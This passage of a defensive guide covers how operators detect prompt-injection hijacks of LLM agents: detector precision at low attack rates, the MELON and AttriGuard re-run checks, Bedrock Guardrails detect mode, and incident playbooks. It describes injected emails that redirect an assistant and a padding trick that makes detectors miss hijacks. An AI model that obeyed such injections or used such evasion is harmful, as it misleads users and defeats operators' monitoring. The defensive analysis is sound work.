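Some attacks need no tool call because the reply itself does the harm, as in Microsoft's example of the slanted news summary. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 66 successful attacks that its own defence, which monitors tool calls, had missed. In 48 of them, the agent could achieve the attacker's goal in text, such as by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

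An alert about a finished session also comes too late to stop the first harmful action. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on simulated banking tasks. In 89% to 100% of hijacked sessions, depending on the model, the agent complied immediately after reading the injection. An analyst can still cancel a pending payment, warn the people affected and remove the malicious text before another session reads it.

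### Failed tool calls

An attack that fails may also leave a trace, which is why David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. An injected email might ask for a tool that the builder's assistant doesn't have, for example, or for a file it isn't allowed to open. But tool calls also fail for innocent reasons:

- The model makes a formatting mistake. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, saw many harmless runs in which Llama 3.3 70B left out a closing brace or made a similar slip, so the application couldn't read the call. A version of the model with extra security training completed 78% of harmless tasks instead of 60%, and the researchers attribute most of the gain to better formatting.
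- The model invents a function. This can happen during an attack too, and it explains four of the 66 attacks that MELON missed.
- A password has expired, a service is down or the application has sent too many requests.
- The user asks for something the agent has no permission to do.
- A guardrail blocks a harmless call, and the agent tries again.

Suppose a failed tool call occurs in half of the sessions with an attempted attack and in 5% of other sessions. If one session in 10,000 contains an attempt, a session with a failed call has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. A single failure is therefore worth logging but doesn't justify an alert. Several failures are more suspicious if they follow emails from the same sender and involve tools the task didn't need. An operator can find such groups by recording the type of each error and what the agent had just read.

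### Twelve false alerts for each real one

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how useful a detector's alerts would be if hijacks were rare. In the eleven earlier evaluations it reviews, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

The researchers used two collections of session traces. The first, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 sessions written by a language model, covering five areas including email and banking. Of these, 5,536 are hijacked sessions, 4,000 are ordinary, 1,500 are harmless but look suspicious, and 1,500 show the agent resisting an attack. The second collection contains 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones from recorded runs of five commercial models on AgentDojo.

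The simplest detector used ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tool outputs. A combined detector added how often the agent called each tool, and a sequence detector also used the order of the calls. A text detector used every word in the trace, including the injected text. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of hijacked sessions in the training data and kept it fixed during testing.

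The combined detector had an AUROC (another name for the AUC) of 0.879, so it would score a hijacked session above a normal one 87.9% of the time. At its threshold, the detector flagged 77.1% of hijacked sessions (the true-positive rate, TPR) and 19.2% of normal ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). If a share π of all sessions are hijacked, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

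At an attack rate of 2%, this gives

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.771}{0.02 \times 0.771 + 0.98 \times 0.192} = \frac{0.0154}{0.2036} \approx 0.076$$

Of 1,000 sessions, 20 are hijacked, and the detector flags about 15 of them along with 188 normal ones, or 12.2 false alerts for each real one. Assuming an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing all 203 takes about 34 hours, or 2.2 hours for each hijack found. If 45% of the sessions were hijacked, as in some of the earlier evaluations, the same detector would have a precision of 77%.

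The next table gives the results on AgentDrift at a 2% attack rate, with ten minutes per review:

| Detector | AUROC | Hijacks flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 | 49 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 | 34 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 | 10 |
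| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% | 15 | 2.5 |

The text detector's results look excellent mostly because it relied on artefacts of how the data was made. The token "2026" occurred in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, a rule that searches for five fixed attack phrases separates hijacked from harmless sessions almost perfectly, but a real attacker would not have to use those phrases.

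Precision also depends on how many harmless sessions look suspicious. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of harmless but suspicious-looking ones. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one looked suspicious. An assistant whose users often make unusual requests will therefore trigger more false alerts than one with a narrow job.

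A precision of 7.6% can still justify a review. In the earlier cost example, a compromise could cost 10,000 and a review cost 20. Even if 90% of the loss has already occurred when the analyst arrives, reviewing one alert prevents an average loss of about 76. But the 7.6% figure depends on an assumed attack rate of 2%. At 0.1%, precision falls to 0.4%, and each review prevents an average loss of only about 4, less than its cost. At the rate of one in 10,000 used elsewhere, precision would be about 0.04%.

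### New tools and a second benchmark

Operators add tools to their agents, so Abbasi and colleagues tested how well detectors work on tools that were not in their training data. They hid a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions. Among the three detectors that did not use the text, the sequence detector had the highest AUROC with every name visible (0.936), followed by the combined detector (0.879) and the behaviour detector (0.830). The ranking changed when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. With every name hidden, the sequence detector's AUROC fell to 0.674 and the combined detector's to 0.787. The behaviour detector ignores tool names, so its AUROC did not change and was now the highest of the three.

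The number of alerts would change even more. The sequence detector flagged 4.5% of normal sessions when it recognized every tool and 73.7% when it recognized none. At a 2% attack rate, its false alerts would rise from 44 to 722 per 1,000 sessions. An operator who replaced all of an agent's tools could mistake the increase for a large attack.

The main cause was that the sequence detector represents every unfamiliar tool with the same code, which never appeared in its training data. The researchers trained another version after replacing a random 20% of the tool names with this code. This version was as accurate as the original on familiar tools, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid. Its AUROC still fell to 0.794, because tool names carry information.

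This fix doesn't help against an attacker who manipulates the features the detector measures. Hijacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to have short tool outputs, and the detectors had learned to treat long ones as a sign of safety. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected output, the share of hijacks flagged fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the combined detector and from 68.2% to zero for the sequence detector. The researchers did not test whether an agent would still obey the longer injections.

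Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.473 to 0.520. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same types of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's difficulty does not explain the failure. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a hijack, so the study cannot show which difference caused the failure.

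High published scores need the same caution. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.983 for DriftNet on AgentDrift, using test data in which 45% of sessions were hijacked. They acknowledge that all the data is synthetic and comes from a single generator. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's design because its code was not public. Their version had an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on AgentDojo.

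### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall set of security tools, needs no training on hijacked sessions. It is a prompt for a general-purpose language model, which is given the user's request and the agent's actions so far and judges whether the latest step serves a goal that didn't come from the user. For the builder's stray email, the model would compare "answer anyone who is waiting for me" with a message to an unknown address. The model receives the tool calls but not their outputs, so it doesn't receive the injected email.

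Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and on a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They checked each step and flagged the session if the model objected to any of them. On AgentDojo, the AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, far above the detectors trained on AgentDrift. The number of false alerts varied much more:

| Model and benchmark | Hijacks flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
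|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% | 188 |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 55 |

On AgentDojo, Claude produced about two false alerts for each real one, which an analyst could manage. This estimate is uncertain because there were only 392 harmless sessions, and the 95% interval for precision runs from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the same model and prompt would produce about 17 false alerts for each real one. Operators can find out which result is closer to their own application by running the monitor on a few hundred of their own sessions.

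The AgentDojo results may be optimistic, since Meta also evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. Still, the monitor usually did not flag failed attacks. Of the 4,987 AgentDojo sessions in which the attack failed, Llama flagged 21.2% and Claude flagged 6.3%. These alerts would be false positives if the goal is to detect hijacked agents, but an analyst might still want to know about the attempts.

### Re-running the agent to confirm an alert

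To test what caused a suspicious call, an application can change part of the prompt and ask the model for its next step again. The application compares the proposed calls without running them, so the test can't cause side effects such as sending a second email.

MELON re-runs the model with a different user request. For the builder's assistant, it would keep the four emails but replace the builder's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. If the model again proposes sending the correspondence to the strange address, the proposed call must have come from the emails, because the builder's request is no longer there. MELON compares the meaning of the calls instead of their exact wording. It also keeps calls from earlier re-runs for comparison, since a model with no other task may follow the injection sooner.

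With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks, which is reasonable, but an analyst would still find that the user had asked for the action. MELON roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

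AttriGuard keeps the user's request unchanged and has another model rewrite the tool outputs so that they contain the same facts but no longer address the agent. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." If the agent no longer proposes the original tool call after reading the rewritten outputs, AttriGuard blocks that call. If the agent proposes the same tool with different details, a further model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

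He and colleagues compared the two methods on AgentDojo. The attack figures are averages over four fixed attacks, and the times were measured during one of them:

| | No defence | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks completed, Gemini | 57.6% | 54.4% | 67.4% |
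| Harmless tasks completed, Llama | 59.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Seconds per task, Gemini | 11.5 | 16.6 | 32.4 |
| Seconds per task, Llama | 14.2 | 29.5 | 41.2 |

AttriGuard takes about three times as long as an undefended agent and uses about twice as many tokens on Llama. When a program kept rewriting the injection for up to 200 attempts, attacks with Gemini succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 7% against AttriGuard. This comparison comes from the AttriGuard paper. MELON did much better on Llama in the MELON paper's tests, which used a partly different set of attacks.

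A more serious problem is that legitimate actions may also depend on tool output. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the tool output influences the payment, but the user still chose who gets the money. An injection that redirects the payment to Mallory also works through tool output, so a test that checks only for influence may not distinguish the two payments.

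They built 24 cases of this kind and ran each action through AttriGuard ten times. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often. Its final judge rejected 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. However, 57.5% of unauthorised calls never reached the judge, because the agent proposed exactly the same call in the re-run and AttriGuard let it through.

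The results were better when the agent could continue after a block. In 70 runs of 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting text in the tool outputs, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The agent did what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, but after none of the nine blocks on authorised actions.

Neither method was designed to check another detector's alerts, but using one this way would require fewer re-runs. The application would re-run only the 203 sessions that the combined detector flags, which are a fifth of the total. Suppose the re-run confirms 90% of the real hijacks and wrongly flags 9.28% of the normal sessions, as MELON does on harmless tasks. About 14 real alerts and 17 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 7.6% to about 44%, and the analyst's work would fall from 34 hours to about five.

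This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a harmless payment to an account the agent had to look up. If the re-run confirmed alerts at the same rates as in the 24 constructed cases, a confirmed alert would be no more likely to be real than an unconfirmed one. An operator should therefore test the combination on harmless sessions in which the agent has to look up a recipient or an account number. The operator also shouldn't close an alert just because the re-run failed to confirm it.

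The application can run the test before it carries out an irreversible call. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call, instead of blocking it, to reduce the harm of false positives in long tasks. The builder can tell immediately whether he meant to send the correspondence to that address, whereas an analyst might have to ask him.

### What happens when most alerts are false

Security teams use the term alert fatigue for what happens when people receive too many false alarms and begin to dismiss alerts without reading them properly. None of these studies tested human reviewers, so the size of the effect for hijacked agents is unknown. The incentive to dismiss alerts is clear, though, because at a precision of 7.6%, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time. If haste made the analyst overlook half of the real alerts, the share of hijacks that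 someone noticed would fall from 77% to 39% with the same detector.

Raising the threshold until the number of alerts is manageable can do as much damage. Abbasi and colleagues tried a version of this in areas missing from the training data, using 200 unlabelled sessions to choose a new threshold that restored the usual number of alerts. The sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks. The operator would have seen a normal number of alerts and no sign that the detector was missing most hijacks. To notice this, someone has to plant a few test attacks in the agent's sessions and count how many produce an alert.

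It is safer to make each review quicker. An alert can show the user's request, the suspicious call and the text the agent read just before it, so the analyst doesn't have to search the whole trace. DriftNet tries to find that text automatically by labelling each step as harmless, the point where an injection entered, part of the hijack, or an injection the agent resisted. In AgentDrift's test data, it found the exact entry point in 98.7% of hijacked sessions. If it worked as well on real traffic, the analyst could use the labels to see which email to remove and which actions to reverse.

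## Recording before enforcing: detect mode in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Many commercial guardrails (filters outside the model that check its inputs or outputs against a policy) have a setting that lets an operator test them on live traffic before they block anything. In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, this setting is detect mode, in which the guardrail checks each prompt and reply and reports what it found, but lets everything through.

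### What the guardrail checks

Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, that gives companies access to language models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* lists six kinds of safeguard:

- Content filters look for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks.
- Denied topics are subjects the operator has ruled out.
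- Word filters look for particular words.
- Sensitive information filters look for personal data, such as names and phone numbers, and for patterns the operator defines.
- Contextual grounding checks look for claims that the source material does not support.
- Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to find factual errors.

Most of these are weak evidence of compromise. An insult in a reply breaks the operator's policy whether an attacker caused it or the model made a mistake. The prompt-attack filter is more relevant, though a flag on a prompt shows only that someone may have attempted an attack. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (November 2025) announced a check for replies that disclose the system prompt, a kind of leak that canary tokens also detect. An operator whose canaries all begin with the same characters could search for them with a custom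 pattern in the sensitive information filter.

### Block, mask or detect

According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail can respond to what it detects in three ways. It can block the content and replace it with a standard message. For sensitive information only, it can mask each item with a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} and let the rest through. It can also take no action and return the finding in a trace, a structured record of its assessment.

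Masking does less damage than blocking when the text is for a person to read, but it can still break a tool call. For example, an application that filters its outgoing emails might try to send one to "{EMAIL}".

The settings are easy to misread because the guardrail's confidence that a text is harmful and the strength of the filter are both rated low, medium or high. A high-strength filter blocks even content rated harmful with low confidence. In AWS's example, an operator sets the violence filter to high but the action to "NONE". The trace shows that the guardrail detected violence with low confidence and took no action. If the operator would not want to block that text, AWS suggests lowering the strength to medium or low and repeating the evaluation.

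The builder's trade could easily produce such a result, since his emails discuss knocking through walls and ripping out kitchens. Suppose the company that supplies his assistant runs the violence filter at high strength in detect mode for a week, and it flags 700 replies, 600 with low confidence, 80 with medium and 20 with high. Because the trace records the confidence each time, this one run shows what every setting would have done:

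| Filter strength | Confidence needed to block | Replies it would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 20 |
| Medium | Medium or high | 100 |
| High | Low, medium or high | 700 |

With blocking switched on from the start, the company would have learned this from 700 interrupted customers.

Detect mode cannot show what happens after a block. A user might rephrase the request and carry on, or give up. An agent might find another route or abandon a task halfway through. The operator should count affected sessions instead of flags, since one session may trigger several flags.

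### Similar settings in other interfaces

Amazon also offers a version of the guardrail that never blocks. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves the decision to the application, which can block the text, try again or send it to a person. The application can call the interface at any point, including after a tool returns a result and before the agent runs the next tool. This lets it check an email for injections before the model reads it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) adds that jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage are separate checks, so an operator can respond differently to each.

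Numeric scores also allow two thresholds. An application could block above 0.9 and log everything above 0.5, which would keep a record of near misses after blocking begins. But the protection depends on the operator's own code, so the check has no effect if a programmer forgets to act on the score.

Google's equivalent, Model Armor, has the settings "inspect only" and "inspect and block". The filters block by default, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API*, so a developer who wants a trial run has to select "inspect only". Like Amazon's scores, Model Armor only detects problems when an application calls it directly, but it can block content itself when integrated into Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform. Microsoft also distinguishes detecting from blocking, with separate alerts for jailbreaks that were blocked and those that were only detected.

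### A guardrail that stalls work without a false alarm

AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes another way a guardrail can interrupt legitimate work. In its scenario, a company gives a coding assistant to 15 developers after a successful pilot with two. Within minutes, code completions stall and error messages appear. The guardrail is running so often that the team has exceeded its usage limits, so Bedrock is rejecting requests even though the guardrail has not wrongly flagged any code as an attack.

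By default, the guardrail checks a reply every 50 characters while the model is writing it. A function of 5,000 characters needs 100 checks, and 15 assistants each writing one need 1,500. AWS describes this as 1,500 requests per second, but that would require each assistant to write 5,000 characters a second. At 250 characters a second, the total would be 75 checks a second. At either speed, checking one function in 50-character pieces uses 100 units instead of five, because AWS meters usage in units of 1,000 characters and counts a shorter fragment as a full unit. Each additional type of policy adds another 100 units.

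AWS recommends checking every 1,000 characters, or only where text crosses a trust boundary, such as when a user submits a request or the assistant saves a file. It also advises against checking the model's intermediate reasoning and against rechecking the system prompt and earlier conversation on every turn.

These changes save capacity, but AWS's sample code for agents leaves gaps that matter for prompt injection. It checks the user's request, the final reply, and calls to tools that write files or run commands, but not tool outputs, where indirect injections arrive. Its list of dangerous tools doesn't include sending email, so it would also miss the builder's stray message. Another sample cuts finished files into separate 1,000-character pieces, so a password split across two pieces could escape detection. Overlapping the pieces would fix this, as it does for canary tokens.

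Detect mode runs the same checks as blocking, so it probably uses as much capacity. An operator who turns it on for all traffic, expecting no effect on users, could still cause the stalls in AWS's scenario. But a trial on full traffic would at least reveal the problem, which the two-developer pilot did not.

Coding can also cause false alarms. For example, a developer might tell an agent to ignore generated files, and the word "ignore" often appears in attacks. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that Amazon is testing a check that also considers the system prompt and relevant earlier turns, partly to avoid this error. The announcement gives no figures for how much it helps.

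### A trial on 100,000 replies a day

AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* (2026) advises operators to test in detect mode before blocking live traffic and to choose the filter strength by testing for false positives. Turning the recorded flags into a decision takes some statistics. If a hypothetical application produces 100,000 replies a day and its guardrail flags 0.5% of them as signs of manipulation, it records 500 flags a day, or 3,500 a week.

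The operator draws 200 of the week's flags at random for review. Taking the first 200 would cover only part of one day, and taking the 200 with the highest scores would make the guardrail look more precise than it is. Reviewers need the session trace as well as the reply.

Suppose they find that four of the 200 replies were manipulated. The estimated precision is 2%, but another sample might have contained two or seven. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true value and works reasonably well even when a sample contains few real attacks:

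$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of real attacks in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.02$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The guardrail therefore flags between four and 25 manipulated replies a day.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. The next table gives the expected cost per flag if a wrongful block costs 50 because the user has to ask again, and if it costs 2,000 because a long task fails. As before, it assumes that a compromise costs 10,000, a review costs 20, and 30% of the loss occurs before a reviewer acts.

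| True precision | Log | Alert | Block, user asks again | Block, long task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80 | 44 | 50 | 1,984 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 49 | 1,960 |
| 5% | 500 | 170 | 48 | 1,900 |

If the user only has to ask again, blocking is the best option at 2% and 5% and only slightly worse than alerting at 0.8%, so the operator can start blocking without a larger sample. If a block ruins a long task, alerting is best across the whole interval. But reviewing 500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, so the operator would probably need a stricter threshold or a quicker second check.

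The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers who misjudge a reply or attackers who later change their methods.

The operator could then switch on blocking for 5% of users and leave the rest in detect mode. This would produce about 25 blocks a day. Comparing the two groups would show how often people abandon their tasks after a block, which the operator cannot learn from detect mode alone. With so few blocks, it might take weeks to detect a small difference. If the share of flagged replies later jumps from 0.5% to 2% after a model update, the operator should review a new sample, because the old precision estimate may no longer hold.

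### Attacks that the guardrail did not flag

Reviewing flagged replies shows how many flags are false, but not how many attacks the guardrail missed, because those are among the 99,500 replies a day that it didn't flag. A guardrail that catches ten manipulated replies a day has a recall of 100% if there are only ten, but 1% if there are 1,000. The flagged replies, and therefore the precision, could be the same in both cases.

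The operator therefore has to review some unflagged replies too, but attacks are so rare that a small sample proves little. When reviewers find no attacks in a random sample of *n* unflagged replies, the true share of attacks among all unflagged replies could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 200 replies, that is 1.5%, or nearly 1,500 missed attacks a day. For 3,000 replies, it is 0.1%, or about 100 a day, so recall could be as low as 9%. Reviewing 3,000 replies at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

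Reviewers can find missed attacks faster by checking the sessions where attacks are most likely, such as those where the agent read a stranger's email and then sent something. Running the filter at high strength in detect mode also helps, because it records low-confidence detections that a lower setting would ignore. Neither method gives an unbiased estimate of recall by itself. With test attacks, reviewers can directly count how many the filter misses, but only for the kinds of attack the tester thought of.

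### What logging costs

Detect mode doesn't interrupt users, but it also lets attacks continue. In the example, ten flagged attacks a day at 10,000 each cost 100,000. Blocking would cost 24,500 a day if each of the 490 daily false alarms cost 50, so a week in detect mode would cost about 530,000 more than a week of blocking. If each false alarm cost 2,000, blocking would cost 980,000 a day and detect mode would be much cheaper.

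A trial should therefore be short when a block does little harm. While a new guardrail runs in detect mode, the operator can also have reviewers act on the real attacks they find and keep in place existing protections, such as blocking canary matches.

Logs also create a privacy risk. Model Armor has an option to record all user prompts and model responses along with the detector's results, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings*. For the builder's assistant, the log would become a second copy of much of his mailbox, including messages from clients who don't know about the assistant. Masking may not solve this, so the operator should check whether the log stores the text before or after the filter replaces the names.

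An attacker may target the log itself. Zhang and colleagues include telemetry tampering (interfering with a system's monitoring data) in their list of 14 threat categories and the routes each can take. An operator can reduce this risk by storing the log where the application can add records but not change or delete them.

### What to record at each stage

Zhang and colleagues propose records for each stage of a request. In addition to the document details described earlier, their lists for prompt injection and adversarial inputs (text or images designed to evade safety checks) include:

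| Stage | What to record | What might suggest an attack |
|---|---|---|
| User's request (1) | The raw text, a version with standardised Unicode characters, and the number of invisible characters | The two versions differ greatly |
| Retrieved documents (part of 3) | Which documents rank highest for each question | One document dominates the results for unrelated questions |
| Tool descriptions and outputs (2 and 5) | The fields, data types and lengths, and whether the text reads as data or as an instruction | A field meant for "true" or "false" contains a sentence |
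| Assembled prompts (3 and 6) | Where the application inserted outside text | The text comes at the end, where a model is more likely to obey it |
| Images and files (1, 3 and 6) | The metadata and any text extracted from the image | The extracted text gives orders or doesn't match the caption |

They also suggest recording whether the application reuses an intermediate output as a later input. That record could help trace how one poisoned email affected several steps.

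The paper argues for this scheme but doesn't measure its performance, so the table doesn't show how many attacks each record would reveal or how many false alarms it would cause. Some of the signs are probably common in harmless traffic. A user who writes in several scripts may produce unusual Unicode, and an FAQ page may rank highly for many different questions. Before attaching alerts to these signs, an operator could log them to find out how often they occur.

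All these signs concern the model's input. To judge unexpected output, the operator also needs the tool calls from stage four, the reply from stage seven and the guardrail's findings on both. The same record should include the version numbers of the model, system prompt and guardrail, to help explain any sudden rise in flags.

Keeping everything for every request would maximise the privacy risk. A compromise is to keep counts, versions, document identifiers and hashes for all requests, keep full text only for flagged sessions and a random sample of others, and set a date for deletion. The sample provides the unflagged replies that reviewers need. But a hash doesn't preserve the text, so anyone investigating an unflagged attack may find that the decisive email is gone.

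An operator can set up a rule that searches the guardrail's log and alerts a person to certain patterns, but switching to detect mode may stop the alerts. *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes a rule for Bedrock that runs every ten minutes and looks for repeated high-confidence blocks. In detect mode, the guardrail records the action as "NONE" instead of "BLOCKED", so the rule would presumably find nothing, even during an attack that the guardrail had detected. The operator should change the rule to search for detections, whatever the action, and send a test attack through the application to confirm that someone receives the alert.

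## From an odd output to a declared incident

Whoever receives an alert about an odd output has to decide whether to declare a security incident. A declaration brings in people who can switch off a tool, preserve evidence and talk to lawyers. Several organisations have published procedures for incident response, but these give much more advice on how to organise a response than on how strong the evidence should be before starting one.

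### Published procedures

The most detailed guidance is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS. Under this framework, an investigation can begin with an automated signal, such as a classifier's flag or unusual token use, or with a user complaint. Responders confirm whether a security incident has occurred, match it to a list of incident types and estimate which users and data it affects.

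The framework has no test for telling an attack from a model fault, but its list of incidents includes both. The entries include prompt injection, harmless prompts that produce harmful output, and "rogue agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions. The framework's example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". The builder's stray email could therefore count as an incident even if no attacker was involved.

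An "incident commander" is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the shutdown after the commander has consulted legal staff. The coalition advises organisations to decide in advance who holds this authority and what thresholds trigger alerts, but it leaves the threshold values to them. One sample playbook, for poisoned training data, gives an example anomaly threshold of 0.85. The playbook for prompt injection has no threshold.

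OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. It separates two decisions, with one part on the factors to consider before declaring an incident and another on calculating the severity of a declared incident. A stray email that has little effect may still justify declaring an incident, for instance if it shows that a stranger can direct the assistant.

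Microsoft has published an investigator's playbook for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services. The investigator first finds out who used the system, when, and which services were involved, then checks what the system accessed and whether that was expected. After that, the investigator weighs signals such as a suspected prompt injection and concludes that the activity was normal, violated policy or showed signs of compromise. Microsoft's announcement of the playbook gives no numerical threshold and does not specify who may switch a system off.

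For the builder's assistant, this order means checking the forwarded message, its recipient and the emails the assistant opened before giving any weight to a detector's score. This makes sense when most of the detector's flags are false, and it also suits attacks that conventional security tools miss. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that AI incidents can happen without malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion. If a chatbot reveals one customer's data to another, the network log shows an ordinary successful request.

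### The builder's email and the prompt-injection playbook

The coalition's playbook for prompt injection begins by scanning user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends. If it finds an injection, the next step depends on where the text came from:

- For a user's message, the application suspends the session and a person reviews the prompts.
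- For retrieved content, the application filters the document or ranks it lower in search results.
- For the agent's configuration, the operator takes the agent offline.

In all three cases, the application then alerts the security team and records the event.

The builder's case shows two weaknesses in the playbook. The scan may miss an unfamiliar injection, and the playbook would then end without explaining the stray email. Even if the scan finds the injection, the branch for retrieved content deals only with the document, so the assistant can still send more mail. The playbook also lacks steps for preserving evidence, revoking credentials or searching other sessions. The Coalition for Secure AI covers these steps elsewhere in the framework, and an operator can combine them into a fuller procedure.

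To preserve evidence, the operator copies the session trace, the four emails, the sent message and the current system prompt. The coalition recommends making forensic copies before containment and keeping the model's raw output, because the same prompt may not produce the same reply again.

The operator removes the assistant's permission to send mail but lets it keep searching and drafting. This doesn't alter the evidence, so the operator can do it before the copying finishes, and should do it first if the assistant is still sending messages.

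An injection alone does not mean anyone has stolen a password or key, but the operator should replace the mail credential if sent messages match no tool call or if the assistant has leaked the credential in a reply. Microsoft lists revoking an agent's credentials among the containment steps missing from standard security procedures, and warns that analysts without a prepared playbook will improvise.

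To trace the content, the investigator searches everything the model read for the recipient's address, as they would for a phishing link of unknown origin. If the address appears nowhere, they compare the system prompt with its last approved version.

The investigator searches other customers' sessions for the same recipient, sender and text. If assistants in two sessions wrote to the same unknown address, that is much stronger evidence of an attack than a single case, although a model can make up the same address more than once. The search also shows which other customers need a warning.

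### Which steps can start on weak evidence

These steps differ in how much harm they do if the suspicion is wrong:

| Step | Harm if nothing was wrong | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the trace and emails | Private mail exists in one more place | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| Remove permission to send | The builder sends his own replies for a while | Yes, at once |
| Keep the suspect email out of the prompt | The assistant may overlook a client | Yes, if the builder knows which email it was |
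| Replace the mail credential | The assistant stops until someone reconnects it | Mostly, by issuing a new one |
| Take the assistant offline for everyone | Every customer loses the service | Yes, but not the lost work |
| Delete the email, clear the assistant's memory or rebuild its search index | The only evidence may disappear | Only from a copy |

A step is worth taking when *pB* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the probability that the suspicion is correct, *B* is the loss the step would then prevent, and *k* is the cost of the step, which the operator pays whether or not the suspicion is correct. If suspending the assistant's permission to send for two hours costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 8,000, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.25%. If taking the assistant offline for all customers costs 50,000 and would prevent a loss of 100,000, the probability has to exceed 50%.

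One probability is that someone manipulated this assistant, and the other is that the same attack is reaching many customers. A single stray email may be enough evidence of manipulation to justify removing one permission, but a wider attack remains unlikely until the search of other sessions finds a match.

The operator can take the first two steps in the table before declaring an incident or knowing the cause, but should not delete anything until there is a copy. The coalition also advises testing a fix before returning the system to service, including trying to reproduce the attack, and monitoring the system more closely afterwards.

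### Alerts before the attack on Hugging Face

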